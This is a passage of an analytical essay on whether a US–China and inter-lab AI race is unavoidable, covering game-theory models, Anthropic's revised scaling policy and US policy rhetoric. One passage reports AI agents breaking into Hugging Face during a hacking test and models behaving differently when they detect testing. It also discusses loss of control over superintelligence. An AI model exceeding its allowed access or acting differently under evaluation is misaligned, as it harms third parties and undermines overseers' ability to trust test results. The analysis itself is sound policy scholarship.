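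Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone able to build something agreed not to. The essay's best evidence on that question is nuclear weapons, and it is mixed. Nine countries now have the bomb, but South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure. Barnett and colleagues also admit that delay may be possible. This is a large concession, because a treaty that held back the most dangerous systems for twenty years would satisfy most people who want to slow down, and the essay's thesis would still hold. They also don't discuss the possibility that advanced AI might escape its builders' control, so in their account it always benefits whoever adopts it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) rejects their determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop sooner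 than others.

A better argument for inevitability starts from the rivals' incentives. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes as a typical example, points out that a country that loses the race can't retaliate by building its own system, whereas it could answer a missile attack with its own missiles. "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," he writes. Money is already going into the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, dismissed a call for a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The institute pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

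There may also be too many developers for a ban to hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project were 99 per cent likely to honour a ban, the chance that all of them would is about 49 per cent, and any that broke it would probably be among the least careful.

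Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is keeping a treaty may also reveal enough to help the inspectors' side attack it, so governments often prefer the arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. AI makes the problem worse because armies and ordinary businesses use much the same systems. On this view, a campaign for restraint works only where people listen to it. Grace attributes to Alexander the worry that efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States while people elsewhere went faster.

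### When a lead is worth the danger

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the question to a single comparison. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating also creates a danger of catastrophe, which lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, whichever of them accelerated.

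Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a steady country has a 30 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other, and the inevitability view is right. If *c* is 20, the game is a stag hunt.

The belief threshold in this game is the gain divided by the cost. With a gain of 16 and a cost of 20, a country should stay steady only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. If the cost were 160, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. When the fraction is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and forecasts don't affect what a country should do. Below 1, a forecast of racing does the most harm when the fraction is close to 1, because each country then needs to be very confident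 that the other will stay steady.

Some of the model's assumptions favour racing. A second accelerating country adds no danger, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always accelerates too. The model also treats AGI as certain to arrive. In a longer version of the game, the countries earn something each year until AGI arrives. Steady development is easier to sustain there if it earns more than accelerated development during those years and AGI is probably far off. Neither condition seems likely to hold, since customers pay most for the best AI model and many researchers expect AGI soon. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding accumulated risks such as misuse and loss of control to similar games could create conditions for cooperation.

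*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. Building alone then beats a joint pause only if the chance of doom is below *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 per cent. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the other side, so fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

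The more each side fears losing, the more trust a joint pause needs. Suppose racing carries a 20 per cent chance of doom, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, each side should pause when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is worth −5, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will let him live almost for ever may value winning far more than his country does.

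### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would benefit a state that cares only about itself. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. A win by a state that raced carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a win by one that paused carries none. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*, which can be much more than 1.

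How much racing raises a state's chance of winning depends on technological uncertainty (σ). At σ = 0.1, if only one of two equally capable states races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time. The table applies the payoff formula to that case when the winner takes everything.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Rival pauses: value of pausing | Rival pauses: value of racing | Rival races: value of pausing | Rival races: value of racing | Best choice |
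|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Pause if the rival is at least 79% likely to |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Pause if the rival is at least 20% likely to |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause whatever the rival does |

When the two states are equal, both race if *C* is below 1.6, a case the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a stag hunt, which it calls Trust. Above 8.9 each state pauses for its own protection, without needing a treaty, and the paper calls this Safe Harmony.

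The fourth situation, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both states behaved alike, and *C* is 2. The frontrunner should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of extra speed. The laggard should race even if the frontrunner pauses, since racing raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent, so reassuring it about the frontrunner's intentions would not help. Fatalism about the race is therefore justified for the laggard but not for the frontrunner.

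Several of the model's assumptions matter a good deal.

- A "pause" means slow and perfectly safe development. Someone still wins the prize when both states pause, so the model says nothing directly about a permanent ban. If pausing left a 5 per cent risk, the lower boundary for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.
- When the winner takes everything, *C* measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing. A government that thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0 and races. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials may reason this way, as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".
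- The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about that bad.
- Both states know the payoffs, choose once, and act as single decision-makers with no elections to win.

The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that governments' estimates of *C* are probably rising. As evidence it cites opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than the paper implies. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns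 for a ban on superintelligence.

### A prize that would alarm every rival

Katzke and Futerman argue against people who want to race by starting from those people's own assumptions. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and mainly want to survive. If so, they argue, a race would expose a country to three dangers.

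The most immediate danger of racing is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before that happened. A country could avoid such an attack only if its rival hadn't noticed what superintelligence means, if it could build in secret, or if the rival thought it might win. But an unaware rival isn't racing, so there would be no race. Nobody can easily hide a project of that size. And a rival with a real chance of winning must be close behind, which leaves no time for careful safety work.

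A country that got through the AI race might still lose control of the system it built. Rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in ability, which would give engineers the least time to develop controls. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few officials or executives so much power that American democracy might not survive.

The paper concludes that such a race is a stag hunt. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, each state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) of doing the same. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

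Such a state could still end up racing. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, building halves the danger. But if inspections lowered the second estimate to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

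The paper's result depends heavily on the assumption that states want only security. A government that wanted to dominate others might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He meant it as protection, but officials in Beijing have no reason to be sure of that. The danger to democracy also deters racing less than it seems to, because the leaders who decide whether to race might end up with the power themselves.

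Rendall and colleagues identify similar dangers, except that their first is that the United States might lose. They build no formal model and are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. An attack becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also describe how a race could lead to war without a deliberate attack on data centres. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, or misjudge who is stronger because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

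### People can race without a reason to

Most of these models start from what would be best for each state, but people often infer that from what states and companies are already doing, which Katja Grace thinks is a mistake. In TIME, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all cross if they stepped carefully, but one of them may be tempted to sprint. She also wrote that the rewards differ from person to person. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to the public but a great deal to investors and researchers.

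Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that companies are going as fast as they can but denies that this shows speed is good for them, "even selfishly". She imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play would not make the event a chess tournament. The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify putting others at risk and giving up on agreements with rivals who seem too committed to stop. Both justifications depend on speed being in the rivals' interest, and rivals who are merely mistaken about that can change their minds.

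To distinguish the two, she imagines several cities, each trying to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A citizen who sees other cities haul in their horses still has no reason to want the biggest one in his own town square.

The Trojan horse image is a good reply to people who treat a rival's hurry as proof that hurrying is worthwhile, but it leaves out the main reason to worry about rivals. A city that refused the horse would be safe even if its neighbour accepted one, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger every country, including those that refused to build one. A government might therefore decide that the danger is coming anyway and prefer to control the system itself. The RAND model represents a country whose rival has already accelerated as reasoning this way.

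### Where the two sides disagree

Each game model allows for both a race that nobody can escape and one that ends once the rivals trust each other. So people who agree on the logic can still disagree about four facts.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the risk of catastrophe from racing were 5 per cent instead of 15, equally matched states would keep racing unless catastrophe, compared with losing, were 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 30 per cent, that threshold falls to 0.6. Such risk estimates come from surveys of opinion, but there is now some direct evidence of AI systems breaking rules. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They also report that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes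 behave differently, so a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model is safe. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape control, but it makes a risk estimate near zero harder to defend. Such evidence changes the game between two governments only if both see it and each knows that the other takes it seriously.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence on how much the winner of an AI race would gain is indirect. The political scientist James Fearon argues that submarines and mobile missiles would survive even against a very capable AI, because defenders have countermeasures. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If losers kept 30 per cent of the prize, the boundaries in Roussel's model would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9, which would make a pause easier. Signs that AI was rapidly improving itself would strengthen the case for racing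 by making winning look more valuable, but weaken it by making control look less likely.

Most of the 72 projects in the 2020 count had nowhere near the computing power needed to train a leading model. If only five developers mattered and each were 99 per cent likely to honour a ban, the chance that all would honour it would be about 95 per cent. The number of capable developers might not stay small, because better algorithms could eventually let many more groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A ban might then give the world years of extra time but not be permanent.

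It is also unclear whether China, the most important rival, is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear age. The American government has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Public evidence could miss a secret programme, as it did with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. But if China isn't racing, Americans who say they have no choice but to race may be responding to competition that doesn't exist yet.

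Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance with a treaty, because satellites can see the enormous data centres that leading models need, and the treaty could cover only the largest projects. They admit that the plan would work less well if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed far less computing power. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a data centre's size alone what it is for, since companies train and run commercial products in the largest ones. No government has yet inspected a rival's AI data centres under a treaty, so estimates of how well this would work are guesses.

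If the AI race is a stag hunt, inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. If it is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if the treaty also punishes cheating and inspectors discover it early, because it is too late to punish a rival that already has a superintelligence.

States can help each other in some ways even without a treaty, because no government wants its rival to lose control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states share safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes a race less dangerous, which helps if the race is unavoidable but can make an avoidable race more attractive. In the RAND example, lowering the shared danger from 20 to 10 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that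 were going to race anyway each get 50 instead of 40, but countries that would have trusted each other and stayed steady each get 50 instead of 60.

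## What claims of an unavoidable AI race have changed

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country leading in AI would rule the world, and the Chinese government set itself the goal of being a world leader in AI by 2030. A few months later, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both an AI race and describing AI development as a race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a description that would encourage people to collaborate, but they conceded that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", because companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

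Governments carried on as before. More than a dozen had announced national AI programmes by the time CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) repeated the warning. In May 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that US-associated actors had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing while China pursues long-term development. He called the story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. One of his co-authors ends a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, with the same warning.

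### Cause, pretext or description

Suppose a shopkeeper says that Sunday opening is inevitable and then starts opening on Sundays. He may have believed his rivals were about to do the same. He may have wanted the extra income all along and needed a reason to give his staff. Or the shops across the street may already have been opening on Sundays, and he was only describing what he saw. His statement is the same in all three cases, so an observer has to look at what else he and his neighbours do to tell which is true.

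| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Cause: the claim changed behaviour | People who believe it act differently from people in the same position who don't, and change course when they learn it was wrong |
| Pretext: the claim justified what the speaker wanted anyway | The speaker wanted the same thing earlier, for other reasons, and ignores the claim when acting on it would be expensive |
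| Description: the claim reported existing pressure | The pressure is visible before anyone makes the claim, and rivals who never made it behave the same way |

More than one explanation can be true at once, since people often believe what suits them. A claim can also be a pretext for the speaker and still cause the listener to act. If the shopkeeper's story convinces the bakery next door to open on Sundays, a belief caused the opening, whatever his own motives were. The fatalism objection's third premise, that expecting a race leads people to race, therefore requires only that someone acted on what was said about races, whether or not the speakers were sincere.

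### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and said the project would support regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent him a plan to create the first general AI, and Musk agreed to it. In December they and others announced OpenAI, with a billion dollars in pledges. The emails became public in 2024 as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

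Altman was a fatalist about whether AI would be built, and he gave no reasons, but he thought it mattered a great deal for the outcome who built it first. He went straight from the danger to the question of who should act, like the British officers who in 1903 never considered the possibility that neither Britain nor Russia would build a railway.

The belief probably changed what he did. In February 2015 he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and soon afterwards he called for governments to regulate it. Those fears could have been a reason to campaign against AI, but because he believed it could not be stopped, they became a reason to build it. He also expressed this belief in private, where he had no public to impress.

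But Altman's email to Musk was also a pitch. Altman started companies for a living, and Musk was rich and known to be worried about Google's AI. Altman was right that work on AI would continue, because Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and was plainly ahead. He could not have been describing a race between laboratories, though, because Google had no close rival.

OpenAI was founded partly to keep Google from developing advanced AI first. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competing product within about ten weeks. By then, several OpenAI employees had left to found Anthropic. The attempt to keep Google from being first had led to at least two more competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to faster development.

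Someone else might have done the same a little later. Google researchers had published the design behind all these chatbots in 2017, and anybody could use it. So the founding of OpenAI may have brought the race forward by a few years without being necessary for it. The best evidence on Altman's motives would be a record of the founders asking whether a halt was possible and what they would do if it were. The emails that have come out are mostly about money, staff and control.

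### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how seriously it took safety. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and also sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

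Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that stopping Anthropic's model training would not help anyone. The company also observed that the government's priorities had moved towards competitiveness and that safety had made little progress in Washington.

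This is closer to what Hirschman called a perversity argument than to fatalism, because Anthropic thinks that pausing alone would make things worse. Its description of the situation was largely accurate, since its competitors were spending enormous sums and no American law would have made them stop. Other companies had reached similar positions without ever making Anthropic's promise. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had also used this reasoning before. Its 2023 policy had an exception for an emergency in which a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe, and the 2024 version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor had crossed the same danger threshold without any.

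The change was also convenient for Anthropic, which raised $30 billion that month from investors who would not have welcomed a pause. In the same week as the change, it refused a Pentagon demand to drop two limits on the military use of its models, at the risk of losing government business. The refusal shows that Anthropic would risk business for some of its principles, but not that it would have done so for this one.

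If five companies were building the most capable models and each followed Anthropic's new rule, at least four would not pause, because at most one can have a significant lead. If the race were close, none would pause, however dangerous the models became. Under the old promise, each would stop as soon as its safeguards fell behind. The new rule makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, roughly the same rule is best for a state that is far ahead, and for one that knows its equally matched rival will race, when a catastrophe would be about twice as bad as losing. But if all the companies follow the rule, they will confirm one another's expectation of a race.

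If a serious rival offered to pause under inspection, Anthropic's response would be a good test of whether its stated reason was sincere or a pretext. No rival had publicly made such an offer when the policy changed. There is no sign that any competitor sped up because Anthropic dropped its promise, which may mean that competitors never expected it to pause.

### Selling the race in Washington

Companies began using China as an argument against regulation soon after Beijing announced its 2017 plan, according to Transformer, an online AI policy publication. In 2018, after a scandal over users' data, Facebook's head Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling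 Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test the safety of their most powerful models before releasing them. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

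According to Transformer's account of a New Yorker report, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been using the claim as a sales pitch. In 2015, Altman had used the same phrase for the project he wanted to start.

The AI Now Institute calls the arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage. The claim that America is in a race has also been used to support opposite policies, which is suspicious. Anthropic has argued that America must keep advanced chips away from China to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both could be sincere, since they may disagree about what winning means, but each reached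 the conclusion that suited its business, as Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

Some people call the race unavoidable for reasons other than profit. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* attributes the venture capitalists' warnings to commercial motives, but finds in the early writings of Altman and of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, a deep conviction that the winner will take everything. Transformer has indirect ties to AI companies through its main funder, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its article also draws on research that the author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work are not independent sources.

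It is harder to show that the lobbying worked. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned of Chinese progress and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that is less than half the increase the commission wanted, and private companies were spending more on AI too.

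Warnings about losing to China don't always decide policy, either. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but he said he objected because it regulated models by their size and cost and not by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder safety law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned of losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

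The export controls of October 2022 are better evidence that officials acted on a belief. The Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them, and American companies lost sales as a result. If the race had been only a pretext for helping those companies, the policy would have looked quite different. Some of the officials behind it had worked on catastrophic risks or for Schmidt's commission, and the administration kept tightening the controls as its senior members came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. The fatalism objection doesn't predict that officials would try to slow their rival, but people who think a race can't be stopped may still think they can slow a competitor.

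### The action plan and "mutually assured deregulation"

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 on the same day, and its quality alarmed American investors and officials. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to scrap the order. Sacks was using the race to justify a decision that R1 can't have caused, because the Republican Party had promised the previous summer to repeal the order.

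In March OpenAI sent the government its comments on a forthcoming AI strategy. It mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in support of every proposal. On 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan, which include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres and discouraging states from passing strict AI laws. The administration did not adopt everything the industry wanted. For instance, OpenAI had asked for looser copyright rules on training data, but the plan doesn't deal with copyright. Despite describing AI as a race, the plan also promised safety work, including research on controlling AI systems and government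 testing of models for security risks.

The administration's treatment of chips fits the pretext explanation best. In the plan it promised stricter enforcement of the controls, saying that rivals should not have advanced computing power. Less than five months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a far better chip than any it had been allowed to sell there under the controls. A president who believed the plan's first sentence, and believed that chips decide the race, would probably have refused. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. He may be right, but then keeping chips from rivals is less important than the plan implied.

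Other officials do seem to have acted on the claim. According to Lawfare, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems and declared that "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared in 2018 that officials would accept less reliable systems to move faster, as Hegseth did. It is less clear whether he would have given the order without the claim, since armies have wanted more automation for decades.

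*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether removing rules would help. The policy depends on three assumptions.

- A country that moves faster gains a lead that lasts. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
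- Rules slow companies down a great deal. He replies that clear rules often help companies, because firms put off investing when they don't know what they might be liable for.
- Getting ahead makes a country safer. He thinks that it does the reverse, since deregulation also makes it easier for enemies to spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and leaves nobody able to control the most advanced systems.

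Abiri's reply to the first assumption is weaker than it looks. Test scores measure how good the models are, but not how many copies a country can run or how soon its army can use them, and a short lead might matter a lot if AI began to improve itself quickly. His approach is still useful because it separates whether there is a race from what follows if there is one. Someone can agree that America is competing with China and deny that this is a reason to drop safety testing. He thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. This is the pretext explanation, but politicians who had honestly misjudged the three assumptions would behave in much the same way.

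The race claim affected a White House decision in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials drafted an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government examine advanced models before release. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one draft allowed up to 90 days for this and that some companies preferred about 14. On 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump postponed the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. By 2 June he had signed a version with a window of up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no power to approve or block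 a launch.

Trump named the race as his reason, so the claim of a race looks like a cause of his decision. But Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* adds that, according to the news site Semafor, he acted after a push from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, and that people in the industry feared for their profits. If Semafor is right, the companies' interest may have stopped the ceremony, and China may have been the explanation he could give in public. A record of the conversations would help settle which it was. If nobody mentioned China before the cancellation, the claim was probably a pretext.

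The claim that an AI race is unavoidable may have limited what officials could do even if few of them believed it. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the administration had limited its own options. It had come to office opposing guardrails of any kind, and now had no better word than "guardrails" for the testing it wanted. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump was still citing competition with China when he rejected a slowdown in September.

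### What China said and did

If talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling, Chinese policy should have moved towards what Americans were describing. In public it has moved only a little. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, focuses on spreading the technology through industry, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI" (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*), but he did not name the United States. Three days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation to develop AI jointly. That suited China, which was behind and had more to gain from sharing.

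The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they are trying to build AGI, but these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to reach AGI first would require. Pooling it would be the clearest public sign that China had joined the race Americans describe, though outsiders might miss a secret programme.

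China's chip industry shows a stronger effect. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in written testimony to a congressional committee that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors in the face of American controls. China had this aim before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of about 204 billion in 2019. The third, in 2024, was 344 billion, about as much as the first two together, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a snowball effect in which each round of American restrictions pushes China to look for new ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly including Taiwan.

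American export controls on chips influenced China more visibly than the rhetoric did. Chinese planners could dismiss a newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war, but not the loss of their chip supply. Race talk may therefore have influenced China indirectly, by first persuading American officials to impose the controls.

One small piece of evidence suggests that the words themselves had an effect. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark reported by one listener, and the speaker had a motive for blaming Washington. But it fits the fatalism objection's prediction that believing a rival will race weakens the people at home who want restraint. Minutes of Chinese policy debates before and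 after that July would be better evidence, but Beijing is unlikely to publish them.

### The case for saying it openly

The rivalry is real, and people have reasonable grounds for pointing it out. China's government wants to lead in AI and equip its army with it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises the idea of a single race to AGI but accepts that the competition is real and the risks genuine. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed the danger of assuming that a rival will keep its word. An elected government also owes voters an explanation when it restricts trade or spends billions on data centres, and it can hardly give one without mentioning the country it is worried about.

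Some people want to win the race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. The argument is coherent, but leaders can always decide that their country's lead isn't big enough yet. Anyone who makes this argument in good faith should be able to say how large a lead is enough and how they would use it. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he stands to profit if the race continues, though he may also be investing in what he believes.

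Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the best case that the outcome is open, because he gives figures. He cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 advanced AI chips in 2026, counted as equivalents of one Nvidia model, and that American production will be about 6.89 million. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained that they can't get enough chips. Feith concludes that computing power is China's main weakness, and that the American advantage will last only if the United States and its allies protect it. His forecast depends on policy, so it isn't fatalistic.

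His figures also weaken the usual argument against safety rules. If they are roughly right, American production is between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. America's overall advantage is smaller, because China has other chips, including imported and smuggled ones, and DeepSeek has shown how much its engineers can do with few chips. But an official who believes anything like these numbers and keeps American chips from China has little reason to fear that a 30-day safety review would make America lose the race.

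## Warnings meant to prevent what they forecast

The last premise of the fatalism objection is that Moloch-style writing helps cause what it deplores, so its writers should change or drop it. The writers can reply that they forecast disaster in order to prevent it. An engineer who tells a town that its dam will burst wants the town to repair the dam, and few people would ask her to keep quiet because the news is discouraging.

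### The prophet who hopes to be wrong

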